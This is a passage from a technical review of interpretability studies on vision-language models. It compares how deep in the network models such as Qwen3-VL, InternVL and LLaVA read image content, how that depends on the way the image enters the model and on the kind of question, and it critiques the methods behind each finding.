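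The model gets its position from the last letter written, which the binding heads match to its panel. At the comma, over layers 20 to 25, the model selects the nearest unwritten panel after that position, and the gaze heads read its letter. Gandikota and colleagues found no small set of heads responsible for this selection. When they blocked the comma from attending to the last letter, the model wrote that letter again in 67.8% of lists. On ordinary photographs, blocking the comma from attending to the object already described made the model name it again in 79.6% of cases.

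The gaze heads' output is closer to a concept than a word. When the question was in German or French, it still decoded mostly as English or Chinese words, and another 16 heads in layers 19 to 35 supplied the answer's language. A logit-lens study of non-English answers that tracks only the word the model writes could therefore place the readout in too late a layer.

### What thinking step by step repairs

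A model that reasons before answering writes many more tokens than one that answers directly. Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Access Boundaries in Vision-Language Model Reasoning*, tested whether it still needs the image while it writes them. They let only a limited number of the first generated tokens attend to the image, and only up to a certain layer, then looked for the lowest limits that kept accuracy within five points. The models had to count things, such as the green objects in a simple drawing. The table shows the last layer at which the models needed access to the image for questions about colour.

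| Model | Decoder layers | Short answer | Step by step | Average tokens, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 36 | 25 (69%) | 34 (94%) | 128 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 28 | 20 (71%) | 21 (75%) | 85 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 64 | 43 (67%) | 52 (81%) | 183 |
| InternVL3-8B | 28 | 20 (71%) | 26 (93%) | 105 |
| InternVL3-14B | 48 | 36 (75%) | 36 (75%) | 75 |
| InternVL3-38B | 64 | 45 (70%) | 44 (69%) | 66 |

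Osaka and colleagues emphasise how little the boundary moves when replies become about 50 times longer, but in three of the six models it moved up by six to nine layers. Part of this shift comes from a stricter target, since step-by-step replies were often more accurate and the intervention had to preserve the higher score. When the 32B Qwen model only had to match its short-answer accuracy, the boundary returned to layer 43. The 3B model still needed access to the image up to layer 33 under the same looser target.

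The pattern held under two controls, which makes the result more trustworthy than an ordinary knockout's. In one, the researchers sent the blocked attention to a dummy token so that the weights on real tokens did not grow. In the other, they also stopped the question's tokens from attending to the image above the cutoff layer.

On 100 yes/no questions about photographs, the 32B Qwen model needed the image up to layer 28 and for only about the first 32 tokens of its step-by-step replies. This is compatible with the list experiments, where the model goes back to the image at every comma. A yes/no question may depend on one or two facts that the model can collect early, while each list item requires it to read something new from the image. Masking also shows only what the model can do without, so the model may still use the image later in its replies when nothing is masked.

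Step-by-step reasoning helped substantially with only some attributes. In the 3B model, it raised accuracy from 58% to 83% for colour, but only from 14% to 19% for size and from 29% to 32% for angle. When Osaka and colleagues replaced the image with text giving each object's attribute, reasoning helped the same model with every attribute, so counting itself was not the obstacle. The models gained most from reasoning on attributes they could report accurately for every object in a scene, although this relationship was much weaker in the 32B model.

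They argue that the models represent the difficult attributes but can't put them into words. In a test on drawings of a single object, a linear probe on the 32B model was far more accurate than the model's own multiple-choice answers, for which guessing would be about 25% accurate.

| Attribute | Probe | Model's own answer |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 100% | 100% |
| Shape | 100% | 100% |
| Angle | 95% | 38% |
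| Location | 97% | 31% |
| Size | 89% | 28% |

The gap is probably real, but these numbers exaggerate it. The probe read the last image token after the last decoder layer. No later step uses that state, so the attribute the probe recovered may never have reached the answer. The model's score also depends on the format. It got 77% right when it had to fill in missing locations for all the objects in a crowded scene. The size labels ran from "xs" to "xl" for shapes 18 to 36 pixels wide. The probe learned the boundaries between these labels from 400 labelled drawings, but the model had to guess them.

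### A long reply has more than one readout depth

In a description that begins "The picture shows a blue bus", the model predicts "blue" from the state at "a", a word it generates only after processing the prompt. A swap at the end of the prompt may therefore have no effect on the colour at any layer, as with the models that probably opened their colour answers with "The". The swap may instead show the depth at which the model makes some other choice, such as whether to describe the picture at all.

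When a model lists objects in an image, it probably reads each one in similar layers, so a depth measured on the first item may hold for the fourth. But the fourth item also depends on the model's record of its progress through the list, which doesn't exist until the model starts writing. If that record goes wrong, the model may skip an object or name one twice, and a test on the first item can't detect this.

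In a step-by-step answer, the model may already have written down the image content that decides the result. Once it has written that the third object is red, its count of red objects can rely on that word. Swapping the image tokens' states at a later token may then change nothing, even if the model misread the colour. To locate such an error, a researcher has to specify both a layer and a position in the reply.

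## How the image's point of entry affects readout depth

Image features can enter a language model once, at the input, or at several depths. The point of entry limits readout depth because a layer can't use features added after it. Granite Vision 4.1-4B, a DeepStack model from IBM, adds image features at intervals up to decoder layer 21, so only layers from 21 on can read the last features added.

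In *Where Vision Becomes Text*, Steinberg and Gal (2026) argue that the way an image enters a model also determines the depth at which the model reads content that has been present for many layers. They tested this on written text in photographs, such as signs and labels. On their main set of photographs, the largest DeepStack models seemed to read the text around the middle of the network, while single-entry models seemed to read it in the first quarter.

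### Erasing written text from the hidden states

Steinberg and Gal measured how written text in a photograph, such as the route number on a bus, affects a model's hidden states. They took 315 photographs from EgoTextVQA, a set taken from the viewpoint of the person holding or wearing the camera, and compared each with a copy in which an image-editing model had painted over the text. At each layer, they subtracted the hidden states for the copy from those for the original to isolate the effect of the text. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. At layer 17 of Qwen3-VL-4B, a single direction accounted for 72.9% of the variation in these differences.

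Next, they ran the model on other photographs and removed the main text directions from the hidden states at a chosen layer:

$$h' = h - \sum_{i=1}^{N} (h \cdot u_i)\,u_i$$

Here $u_1, \dots, u_N$ are the unit-length main directions, and $N$ was usually between one and five. The edit applies to every token, including those in the query and reply. If accuracy on questions about the written text drops sharply, the removed directions carried something the model needed.

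The directions seem to relate to text. When Steinberg and Gal painted over random boxes without text instead of the text itself, the first direction explained only 12.3% of the variation, and removing the resulting directions lowered accuracy by 0.1 percentage points. Three different ways of painting over the text gave similar results.

The table shows the layer where the edit reduced accuracy the most, and the size of that drop in percentage points. OCRBench is a mixed set of text-reading tasks, and InfoVQA consists of questions about infographics. All the directions came from the EgoTextVQA photographs.

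| Model | Entry | EgoTextVQA | OCRBench | InfoVQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B (36 layers) | DeepStack | layer 18 (50%), −69.6 | layer 30 (83%), −30.8 | layer 4 (11%), −22.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B (28 layers) | DeepStack | layer 26 (93%), −62.4 | layer 26 (93%), −20.0 | layer 26 (93%), −72.0 |
| Phi-4-multimodal (32 layers) | Single | layer 8 (25%), −44.3 | layer 1 (3%), −4.0 | layer 10 (31%), −18.0 |
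| InternVL3.5-4B (36 layers) | Single | layer 2 (6%), −75.3 | layer 2 (6%), −69.0 | layer 17 (47%), −29.0 |

Qwen3-VL-8B, which also has 36 layers, was most sensitive at layer 17 on EgoTextVQA.

Steinberg and Gal attribute the differences in the first column to how the image enters each model. They suggest that Qwen3-VL uses its first three decoder layers to combine the added image features, so it can't start reading text in the image until the middle of the network. Phi-4 and InternVL3.5 have all their image features at layer 0 and can start reading the text immediately.

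### What the peaks measure

The explanation fits only part of the table. Qwen3-VL-2B also uses DeepStack, but its largest loss came at layer 26 of 28 on all three datasets. Steinberg and Gal report that its sensitivity is spread over layers 8 to 15 with a late second peak, and attribute this to the model's small size. For Qwen3-VL-4B, the peak moves from the middle of the network to layer 30 on OCRBench and layer 4 on InfoVQA, where it comes earlier than in either single-entry model, reversing the order of the two designs. Steinberg and Gal suggest that different kinds of text depend on different stages of processing. If so, the kind of text affects the depth of the peak at least as much as the entry design does.

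The last image features enter Qwen3-VL-4B after its third decoder layer, about 15 layers before the EgoTextVQA peak. Extra image input over three layers is a weak explanation for a delay that long.

InternVL3.5-4B has a second sensitive band, layers 19 to 22, which Steinberg and Gal treat as a control. Removing text directions there lowered text-reading accuracy by 73.2 points, nearly as much as the 76.8-point drop from removing them in layers 2 and 3. The two edits had very different effects on accuracy on three benchmarks that don't depend on reading text.

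| Directions removed in InternVL3.5-4B | Text-reading loss | Counting | Spatial questions | General questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 78.9% | 69.2% | 64.0% |
| One direction, layers 2–3 | 76.8 points | 69.2% | 15.0% | 40.0% |
| Five directions, layers 19–22 | 73.2 points | 78.4% | 65.5% | 65.0% |

The later band looks more like the place where InternVL3.5 reads text, because editing it stopped text reading and left almost everything else intact. It lies 53% to 61% of the way through the network, close to Qwen3-VL-4B's peak. The comparison is uneven because the later edit covers more layers and removes more directions, but the early edit was less specific. Removing five directions at layer 2 alone cut accuracy on spatial questions to 4%. A model that only lost its vision would still guess some answers correctly, so the edit had probably damaged the text tokens as well.

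Steinberg and Gal take the general damage to mean that feeding in the image at a single point ties text reading to the rest of vision in the early layers. A simpler reading is that the edit damaged the stored image before the model had read it. Later layers can use only what the token states at the current layer contain, plus any image features added later. If an edit removed every trace of the route number from all these states, the model couldn't read the number, whether the edit came at layer 2 or layer 30. The loss is therefore largest at the layer where a few directions capture the text most completely, or where removing them does the most other harm. This need not be the layer where the text moves from image tokens to text tokens.

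An early edit to image tokens is also likely to persist. Krojer and colleagues found that image tokens often keep a cosine similarity above 0.8 with their input state through the middle layers, whereas text tokens often fall below 0.4 by layer 4. Whatever the edit removes from the patches showing the bus at layer 2 is probably still missing when a later layer attends to them.

Paired-image swaps support the same conclusion. Bhutani and colleagues found that InternVL3.5-8B, a single-entry model with 36 layers, could still recover most answers from its image tokens until about layer 14 to 17. That model is larger than the one Steinberg and Gal tested, and the questions weren't about written text, but a model that had finished reading its images at layer 3 would not have been able to recover answers that late.

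The size of the losses is also hard to interpret. In Qwen3-VL-4B, removing five directions at layer 18 lowered the score by 72.7 points, but removing five at layers 17, 18 and 19 together lowered it by only 56.2. Editing more layers should do at least as much damage, so differences of 15 points between neighbouring settings may reflect how the model responds to editing. Editing the image tokens, the query tokens and the final token one group at a time could separate the effect of blocking readout from general damage to the model.

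### Heads selective for written text

Steinberg and Gal support the middle-layer result with an experiment on attention heads. In Qwen3-VL-4B, they ranked all 720 heads by how much more they attended to written text than to the background, then switched off the 93 that favoured text, most of them in layers 17 to 24. Text-reading accuracy fell by 8.2 points, compared with 2.1 points when they switched off 93 random heads. The effect is specific to text reading, since counting improved by 5.0 points, but it is much smaller than the 70-point loss from removing directions.

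They also note that their Qwen peak agrees with *How Do Large Vision-Language Models See Text in Image?* (Baek, Chang and colleagues, 2025), which they cite as placing text-reading heads 50–60% of the way through the network. But that paper studied Qwen2-VL and InternVL2, which both receive the image only at the input. If text-reading heads also sit in the middle of models like these, DeepStack isn't needed to explain their position in Qwen3-VL.

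Baek and colleagues turned long passages of text into images and asked for a number or sentence hidden in them. They gave an attention head a point each time the model wrote a token of the answer while that head's highest attention weight was on an image patch showing the answer. They masked the 20 highest-scoring heads in Qwen2-VL-7B and compared the effect with masking 20 retrieval heads, found in the same way on ordinary text, and with masking 20 random heads. The table gives F1 scores on two sets of questions about document images and two sets of text-only questions.

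| Heads masked | DocVQA (images) | Multi-page DocVQA (images) | Natural Questions (text) | HotpotQA (text) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.3 | 69.1 | 58.0 | 49.6 |
| 20 for written text in images | 59.7 | 47.7 | 56.8 | 47.5 |
| 20 retrieval heads | 67.1 | 62.4 | 36.4 | 37.3 |
| 20 random heads | 75.1 | 67.7 | 57.3 | 48.9 |

Baek and colleagues conclude that the heads for text in images are distinct from the retrieval heads, since the former barely mattered for ordinary text while the latter mattered for both kinds. *From Retrieval to Recognition* (2026), however, reports that the heads used to transcribe whole pages overlap with text-copying heads, and that further training on text recognition mostly keeps the same heads and changes their strength. The two findings are compatible if reading text in an image uses general copying heads plus some specialised ones. The overlap is relevant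 to the point of entry because it appears in both Qwen2-VL, a single-entry model, and its DeepStack successor, Qwen3-VL.

### Giving each entry a different picture

The states at layer 3 of Qwen3-VL already mix features from all its entries. To find out what each entry contributes, Du and colleagues changed the features before they reached the decoder. They took 64 photographs with two distinct objects each and recoloured the objects one at a time, from red to blue, for 128 edits in total. In one run, the input received the recoloured object and the later entries received the original. Another run swapped the two. The model's answer to a question about the object's colour shows whether it depended on the input or the later entries. A question about the unchanged object served as a control.

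The experiment covered nine models: five sizes of Qwen3-VL, two Cosmos3 models that NVIDIA made by training Qwen3-VL further, Granite Vision, and the original DeepStack model. The table gives the share of answers that the edit turned to "blue" for the recoloured object, minus the same share for the control object.

| Model | Blue only at the input | Blue only at later entries |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 41.4% | 0.8% |
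| Qwen3-VL-4B | 69.4% | −0.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 64.5% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 51.6% | 1.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 73.0% | 0.0% |
| Cosmos3-Nano | 60.5% | 0.0% |
| Cosmos3-Super | 75.4% | 0.8% |
| Granite Vision 4.1-4B | 18.0% | 26.6% |
| Original DeepStack (7B) | 4.7% | 59.4% |

All seven models of the Qwen3-VL line answer from the image content that enters at the input. The original DeepStack model answers from the content that enters later, and Granite relies slightly more on the later content. The results for the seven Qwen-based models aren't independent, because the models share one design and in some cases the same starting weights. But the contrast with the original DeepStack is large. Du and colleagues still found it when they rescaled the edits to the same size at both entries for Qwen3-VL-8B, Qwen3-VL-32B and the original DeepStack.

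One possible reason is that the two models add different image information at later layers. In the original DeepStack model, the higher-resolution view adds four times as many image tokens as the input contains, while Qwen3-VL's later features cover only patches that the input already covers. Du and colleagues say they can't isolate the cause, since the designs also differ in projectors, the layers where features enter, and training.

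A model may not need the entry that determines its answer in a conflict. Du and colleagues also set the features of one entry to zero and asked the models about the attributes of objects in 1,000 new photographs (999 for Granite).

| Model | All entries | Later entries zeroed | Input zeroed | Both zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 72.50% | 72.20% | 54.45% | 31.55% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 72.75% | 71.90% | 67.60% | 43.20% |
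| Granite Vision | 73.27% | 51.60% | 11.66% | 1.00% |
| Original DeepStack | 79.50% | 77.85% | 76.05% | 11.45% |

The original DeepStack model follows the later image features when they disagree with the earlier ones, but it loses at most 3.45 points when either set is removed. The replacement value matters here as much as it did in the experiments that erased image tokens at one layer. When Du and colleagues replaced Granite's input features with zeros, its accuracy was 11.66%, but when they used the features' average, it was 69.77%. The DeepStack model did worse with the average, scoring 29.35% compared with 76.05% with zeros.

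### When blur hides the detail

Image features that enter after the input layer may still matter when the input is poor. On drawings of striped shapes, Du and colleagues gave Qwen3-VL-32B later features with the wrong stripe direction. These features changed 20% of the answers when the picture at the input was sharp and 81% when it was mildly blurred. When the later features agreed with the input, the model answered every question correctly at both levels of sharpness, so ordinary accuracy would not have shown the change.

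Despite this influence, the later entries may not be able to repair mistakes. In another test, Du and colleagues blurred the image at every entry, then restored the sharp version only at the later entries. At the strongest blur, Qwen3-VL-8B and Qwen3-VL-32B both lost 50 points of accuracy on stripe direction. Restoring the sharp later features recovered 48 of those points in the 32B model and 8 in the 8B model.

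The two Qwen3-VL models recovered almost nothing on reading tasks. When the answers were given as numbered options, the 32B model lost 50 points on short pieces of text and regained none. On DocVQA, where Du and colleagues lowered the resolution of scanned documents, the two models lost 52 and 46 points on a score that gives partial credit for near matches, and regained at most 3. Reading in Qwen3-VL evidently depends on the features at the input.

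These results weaken Steinberg and Gal's explanation for the mid-network peak. It assumes that combining several sets of features delays text reading in Qwen3-VL, but in that family the extra features determine hardly any colour answers and restore hardly any text answers. The original DeepStack model, whose later entries do determine answers, wasn't part of the text-reading study. The results don't refute the explanation, because the main conflict test is about colour, and the tests with text measured what the later features could repair, not the layer at which the model read the text. Training with several entries may also have pushed text reading deeper into the network, even if the finished model makes little use of them. A direct test would set Qwen3-VL's later entries to zero and repeat the removal of text directions. If the peak stayed near layer 18, the later features couldn't be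 keeping it there.

### Models that can read the image at almost any depth

Cross-attention models offer a different check because their text tokens can read the image in layers spread throughout the network. If the point of entry determined readout depth, such a model might read the image early, late, or evenly across those layers.

Palacios and colleagues tested Llama-3.2-Vision-90B by switching off some of its cross-attention layers. The table shows performance relative to the full model on up to 5,000 questions from each benchmark.

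| Cross-attention layers kept | Multiple choice | Open questions | Spatial benchmark | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only those in layers 10–65 | 108.5% | 96.8% | 96.7% | 103.5% |
| Only those outside layers 10–65 | 34.0% | 45.0% | 50.5% | 39.5% |
| Only those in layers 15–65 | 104.1% | 94.3% | 93.6% | 99.8% |
| Only those outside layers 15–65 | 38.4% | 48.0% | 50.1% | 44.6% |

The model performs as well with only the middle cross-attention layers as with all of them. With only the outer layers it performs badly, and the 40% it keeps may reflect little use of the image. If that figure is a share of the full score, a model given no image could do as well, since LLaVA-1.5-7B keeps 55% of its VQAv2 score without images.

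The band covers more than half the network and 11 of the 20 cross-attention layers, if Palacios and colleagues numbered all 100 layers, counting both kinds. It therefore shows that the ends of the network can be dropped, but doesn't show much about where in the middle the reading happens. That is enough to count against the simple version of the claim, because the image features are equally available near the input and near the output. Training on images didn't move the language model's layers towards any depth either, because Meta left their weights unchanged and trained only the vision parts. Readout depth also varies among models with the same kind of entry. In three single-entry models, the depth at which Palacios and colleagues did the most damage by hiding the image ranged from 25% to 44% of the network.

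Lee, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient LLaMA-3.2-Vision by Trimming Cross-attended Visual Features*, found that in the 11B version the same image features attract attention in successive cross-attention layers, largely regardless of which text token is attending. They ranked the features using the first of these layers and discarded about half of them for all later layers. Benchmark scores hardly changed. On SEED-Bench, for example, accuracy fell from 72.6% to 72.1% with 52% of the features kept. So useful features can be selected very early, even though the larger Llama model depends on cross-attention in its middle layers.

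The text-removal experiment would also be easier to interpret in cross-attention models. The decoder's hidden states don't contain the image, so editing them can't damage it. A peak at layer 2 therefore couldn't come from damage to image tokens that a later layer was about to read.

### Similar regions, different layers

*Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* applies one patching method to five models from four families. Qwen3-VL-8B uses DeepStack, Llama-3.2-Vision-11B uses cross-attention, and LLaVA-v1.6-7B and the 8B and 14B versions of InternVL3 are single-entry models. This range of models brings the study closer than most to a comparison across designs. The 1,000 yes/no questions asked whether an object was in a photograph, and the object was always absent.

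The researchers ran the noise-and-restore test described earlier on every attention and feed-forward step. They labelled a step as grounding if restoring it helped more on questions the model had answered correctly than on those where it had wrongly said "yes". Each of the five models had between 11 and 29 such steps, mainly in the middle to late layers. Switching them off reduced accuracy to about 50%, the level of guessing.

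On a common scale of relative depth, the models' finer, layer-by-layer profiles were barely correlated, with no correlation stronger than 0.33, positive or negative. The two InternVL3 models were no more alike than models from different families. Models with the same entry design therefore didn't read out image content at the same depths.

The evidence that the models share a broad pattern is weaker. The test found no significant difference between them, but with so few steps per model it could easily have missed one. The strongest grounding step in Llama-3.2-Vision-11B is also an exception to the pattern, because it is the attention step of layer 3, a cross-attention layer near the input. This seems at odds with the 90B version, which did well without its cross-attention layers below layer 10. However, the studies used different model sizes, and a yes/no question about an object may require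 less information from the image than the benchmarks Palacios and colleagues used.

Adding noise to the image tokens at layer 0 reduced Qwen3-VL-8B to guessing, which agrees with Du and colleagues. The description of the procedure suggests that the image features entering at later layers stayed clean. If so, they weren't enough for the model to answer even a yes/no question about an object. Salazar and colleagues, who compared pathways rather than layers, had already found much the same ones in Qwen3-VL as in InternVL3.5, where the image enters at a single point, and those in LLaVA-1.5 were close to both.

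### One token that carries the picture

Models with the same point of entry can also route an image in very different ways. *The Narrow Gate* (Serra, Ortu and colleagues, 2024) compares Chameleon, from Meta, and Emu3, from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, with four models built on existing language models, among them LLaVA-OneVision-7B. Chameleon and Emu3 were trained from scratch on images and text together and can generate both. In all six models, the image tokens enter the sequence at the input, followed by a special token that marks the end of the image.

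They blocked the text from attending to either this end-of-image token or all the image tokens before it. The scores below are for questions about pictures (VQAv2) and captions (MS-COCO), with 2,000 examples each.

| Model | Task | Unmodified | End-of-image token blocked | Image tokens blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon-7B | Questions | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Chameleon-7B | Captions | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.27 |
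| Emu3 | Questions | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| Emu3 | Captions | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.54 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | Questions | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | Captions | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.01 |

In Chameleon, most image information reaches the text through a single token, the end-of-image token. Blocking it brings the caption score close to zero, while blocking every image token leaves more than half the score. The pattern is weaker in Emu3, which depends more on the image tokens than on the end-of-image token when answering questions. This makes sense because the end-of-image token comes before the question, so it can hold only a general summary of the picture. LLaVA-OneVision doesn't depend on the end-of-image token at all. However, its score of zero on questions is suspicious because models usually score far higher with no image. The block may have disrupted its answers in other ways.

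To find the depth of the transfer, Serra and colleagues showed the models photographs of animals with the text "This animal is a", and replaced the state of the end-of-image token with its state from a photograph of a different animal. The swap began to change the answer at a relative depth of about 30%. At the most effective layer, it changed the answer to the other animal in about 90% of cases in Chameleon and 75% in Emu3, but it had no effect at any layer in LLaVA-OneVision. A researcher who swapped only the image tokens, query tokens and final token in Chameleon would miss this step, and might conclude that the image content had disappeared in some layers.

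Serra and colleagues propose three causes that may act together: training to produce images as well as text, training from scratch instead of from an existing language model, and an image encoder that records local detail more than meaning. The ability to generate images can't be enough, because two of the comparison models, Janus and VILA-U, also generate images but spread the image over many tokens. The experiments don't separate the other two causes. Training clearly matters, since fine-tuning a model with the end-of-image token hidden from the text removed most of its dependence on that token. Its performance without the token rose close to the original level, although the image still entered at the same place.

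### Changing the entry and keeping the rest

Most of these comparisons are between models that also differ in training data, encoder and language model. Suharitdamrong, Alex and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Evolution of Disguised Visual Context inside the VLM*, avoided this by training their own models with the same vision encoder, training data and language models, at several sizes, and varying only how the image entered. One design put image tokens into the input sequence. The second added cross-attention layers. The third let text tokens attend to image features inside the ordinary attention step of every layer, without adding those features to the sequence.

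The input design did best overall, with its largest leads on video and written text. The researchers attribute the advantage on text to attention between image tokens. A word often covers several patches, and in the input design those patches can exchange and combine information layer by layer. In the other two designs, the image features come straight from the encoder at every layer and never attend to one another inside the language model. Consistent with this explanation, removing text-heavy examples from the training data hurt the input design on nearly every benchmark, including ones without much text, while the other two designs improved on several.

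The designs also differed in how the image representations changed with depth. Image tokens in the row changed gradually from layer to layer, especially in the later layers. In the other two designs, the image features changed abruptly between layers, because each layer had its own learned projection of the encoder's output. A probe trained on image features at one layer would therefore be hard to compare with one trained at the next.

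The entry design affects what a model can read and how the image changes as it passes through the layers, so it could plausibly affect readout depth too. But the researchers didn't locate the layer at which answers stop depending on the image tokens. Running paired-image swaps on these matched models would show whether changing only the entry design moves that layer. This wouldn't cover DeepStack, which isn't one of the three designs.

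## How the question and the language backbone shift the depth

Readout depth also changes with the question, even within a single model. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which has 28 decoder layers, can do without the image tokens from about layer 20 for questions about what a photograph shows, but needs them until about layer 27 for questions about written text. Switching to another model can change the depth by just as much, and some researchers attribute that to the language backbone, the pretrained text model on which a vision-language model is built.

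### The layer after which the image tokens are dispensable

Both figures come from *When Token Pruning is Worse than Random* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025). Engineers speed up vision-language models by discarding some image tokens partway through the network. Wu, Wang and colleagues noticed that the usual methods for choosing which tokens to keep did no better than random choice in the deeper layers. To find out why, they measured how much each image token could still contribute at each layer.

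At layer $i$, they discard every image token except token $k$, let the model continue, and record the probability $p_k$ of the correct answer's first token. They then discard token $k$ as well and record the probability $p_{\text{text}}$, which depends only on what the text tokens have already copied. The token's information at that layer is

$$I_i(k) = p_k - p_{\text{text}}$$

Suppose the model gives "blue" a probability of 0.30 when only one patch of the bus is left after layer 5, and 0.05 when that patch is removed too. The patch's score is the difference, 0.25. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, scores varied widely between patches in the first seven layers. This variation shrank from layer 9, and by layer 16 nearly all scores were close to zero on MME, a broad set of yes/no questions.

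Wu, Wang and colleagues use the term "information horizon" for the layer from which removing all image tokens no longer lowers a model's accuracy. They located it by removing the tokens at one layer, running a benchmark, and repeating this for other layers. In the table, MME, ScienceQA and POPE test recognition, and benchmarks such as TextVQA and OCRBench test text reading.

| Model | Decoder layers | Horizon, recognition-type | Horizon, text reading |
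|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 28 | 20 (71%) | 27 (96%) |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 32 | 15 (47%) | 24 (75%) |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 36 | 20 (56%) | 34 (94%) |

Changing the kind of question moves the horizon by 7 to 14 layers. Wu, Wang and colleagues conclude that models use the image tokens through more layers when the question needs finer visual detail or the model has better vision.

They support their information score by showing that LLaVA does 27.8% better on MME when they remove the lowest-scoring 75% of image tokens at layer 10. This is weak support because the score is computed from the correct answer, so keeping the tokens that push the model towards that answer should raise accuracy almost by construction. The horizon doesn't have this problem, because it is found by removing every image token, which requires no ranking.

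Another weakness of the horizon is that a benchmark may not need the image much. Shi, Yu and Yang (2025), in *Vision Function Layer in Multimodal LLMs*, also removed image tokens from the later layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B. The model scored 68.8% on ScienceQA with the image available in all 32 layers and 65.7% with it in only the first eight, so an early horizon on ScienceQA provides little evidence of when the model reads images. POPE provides better evidence, because the model scored 86.4% with the image in all layers, 86.0% with it in the first 16, and 38.1% with it in the first eight.

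The caution of Salazar and colleagues about ablations applies here too, so the model may normally finish reading before the horizon.

### Swapping the image at a single layer

Shi and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B one layer at a time with paired images. They replaced the image tokens that generated tokens can attend to in one layer with those from another picture, and kept the original tokens in every other layer. The answer should change only if the model reads the relevant content in that layer.

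The two pictures in each pair differed in one respect. For text reading, they showed different words on a blank canvas. For counting, they contained different numbers of objects. For grounding, where the model has to draw a box around an object, the object was in a different place in each.

| Question | Most effective layer | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Counting | about 12 (43%) | 87.4% |
| Drawing a box | 18 (64%) | 100.0% |
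| Reading text | 22 (79%) | 92.8% |

Answering whether an object was present depended mostly on layers 0 to 10, though almost every layer had some effect. Shi and colleagues report the same order in other models, with recognition earliest and text reading last.

The exact layers are less certain than the order. The paper's introduction places counting in layers 14 to 16 rather than at layer 12. The counting and text tests accepted any change in the output, so a swap that garbled the answer would have passed. The box test was stricter because the new box had to match the object's position in the other picture. The recognition test replaced a photograph with a blank canvas, which removes the whole scene, not just the object's identity.

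Long, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Language Prior of LVLMs by Contrasting Chain-of-Embedding*, reach what looks like the opposite conclusion, that the depth depends on the model and hardly at all on the dataset. They ran each question with and without its image and measured how much the final token's state differed at each layer, separately for questions whose answer changed without the image and questions whose answer stayed the same. The two groups diverged at layers 18 to 20 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and at layers 20 to 22 in Gemma-3-4B, on all three benchmarks they examined closely.

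Long and colleagues measure where the image starts to affect the final token, while the horizon is the point where the image tokens stop mattering. On general questions, the two studies agree quite well. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the final token starts to reflect the image at about the layer where the image tokens are no longer needed. But none of Long and colleagues' benchmarks focused on reading text, the kind of question that moves the horizon most. They also chose the layers by inspecting the curves, so a shift of two or three layers between benchmarks could go unnoticed.

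### Handing over a count

Counting is a useful test because a researcher can change the answer without changing the kind of object in the picture. In *Counting Circuits*, Che, Xue and colleagues (2026) made 100 pairs of pictures of black dots on a white background. The pictures in each pair had different numbers of dots, such as three and five, but otherwise matching layouts. They swapped the states of one group of tokens at one layer and recorded how often the answer changed to the other picture's count.

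In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, swapping the image tokens had a strong effect up to layer 15 and much less after that. Swapping the final token began to matter at layer 15 and mattered most at layer 23. Swapping the query tokens had a negligible effect. The count therefore took the direct pathway from the image tokens to the final token, and the handover took place over layers 15 to 22 (54% to 79% of the way through the network). In the logit lens, the correct number was among the ten most likely tokens at layers 19 to 26 and ranked first at layers 27 and 28.

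Che and colleagues also trained a probe, a small neural network, to read the count from the image tokens that cover the objects. Its accuracy rose steeply between layers 15 and 23, which they take as confirmation of the handover. But swapping the image tokens had less and less effect on the answer over these same layers. Because of the causal mask, the final token can't be using the copy of the count that the probe finds there. The image tokens may keep combining information about the dots after the answer no longer depends on those tokens.

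Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B showed the same handover, but LLaVA-1.5-7B didn't. In LLaVA, swapping the image tokens had less effect at deeper layers, but swapping the final token didn't take over. Che and colleagues suggest that LLaVA passes the count directly to the tokens it generates, and that training never fully developed the circuit for passing it to the final token.

LLaVA's result is weak evidence about its readout depth, because the model was bad at the task. It counted the dots correctly in 24.1% of pictures, compared with 76.1% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. If LLaVA's answer to the five-dot picture is "eight", a swap that transfers that answer perfectly produces "eight" rather than "five". LLaVA may also produce another token, such as a space, before the digit, which would fit the suggestion that the generated tokens receive the count.

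The heads that matter also depend on the question. Che and colleagues replaced each head's output with its average, one head at a time, and listed the 20 heads whose replacement hurt performance most on each task. The lists for counting and for tasks that need more reasoning overlapped by more than a third (shared heads divided by all heads on either list). The list for colour questions shared few heads with the others, so a depth measured by asking about the colour of a bus may not hold for a question about how many passengers it carries.

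### Naming an object and drawing a box around it

Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026), in *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models*, compared two requests about the same photographs, one asking which objects were present and the other asking for a bounding box around a particular object. They tested LLaVA-1.5 and InternVL3.5-8B on 2,248 objects. To exclude objects that a model could guess from the surroundings, they kept only those that all the models stopped reporting after an image editor removed them.

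They first blocked all tokens after the image from attending to the object's patches, four layers at a time. This hurt LLaVA most in the early to middle layers and InternVL in the middle to later ones. To test individual heads, they ran each model on 50 photographs with the object removed, each time replacing one head's output with its output on the original photograph. They calculated each head's score like the restoration score, but with perplexity instead of probability. Perplexity is lower the more strongly the model expects the correct answer. Nearly all heads scored close to 0. The exceptions were mostly in layers 11 to 16 of LLaVA (34–50% of the way through the 7B version) and layers 16 to 22 of InternVL (44–61%).

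Within each model, naming and locating objects used much the same range of layers but mostly different heads. Of the ten most important heads for each task, the two tasks shared two in LLaVA and one in InternVL. Switching off the naming heads also made the bounding boxes much worse, so the models probably identify an object before they locate it. This resembles the order Shi and colleagues found, with recognition before grounding, but changing the question moved the depth far less here than in the horizon study.

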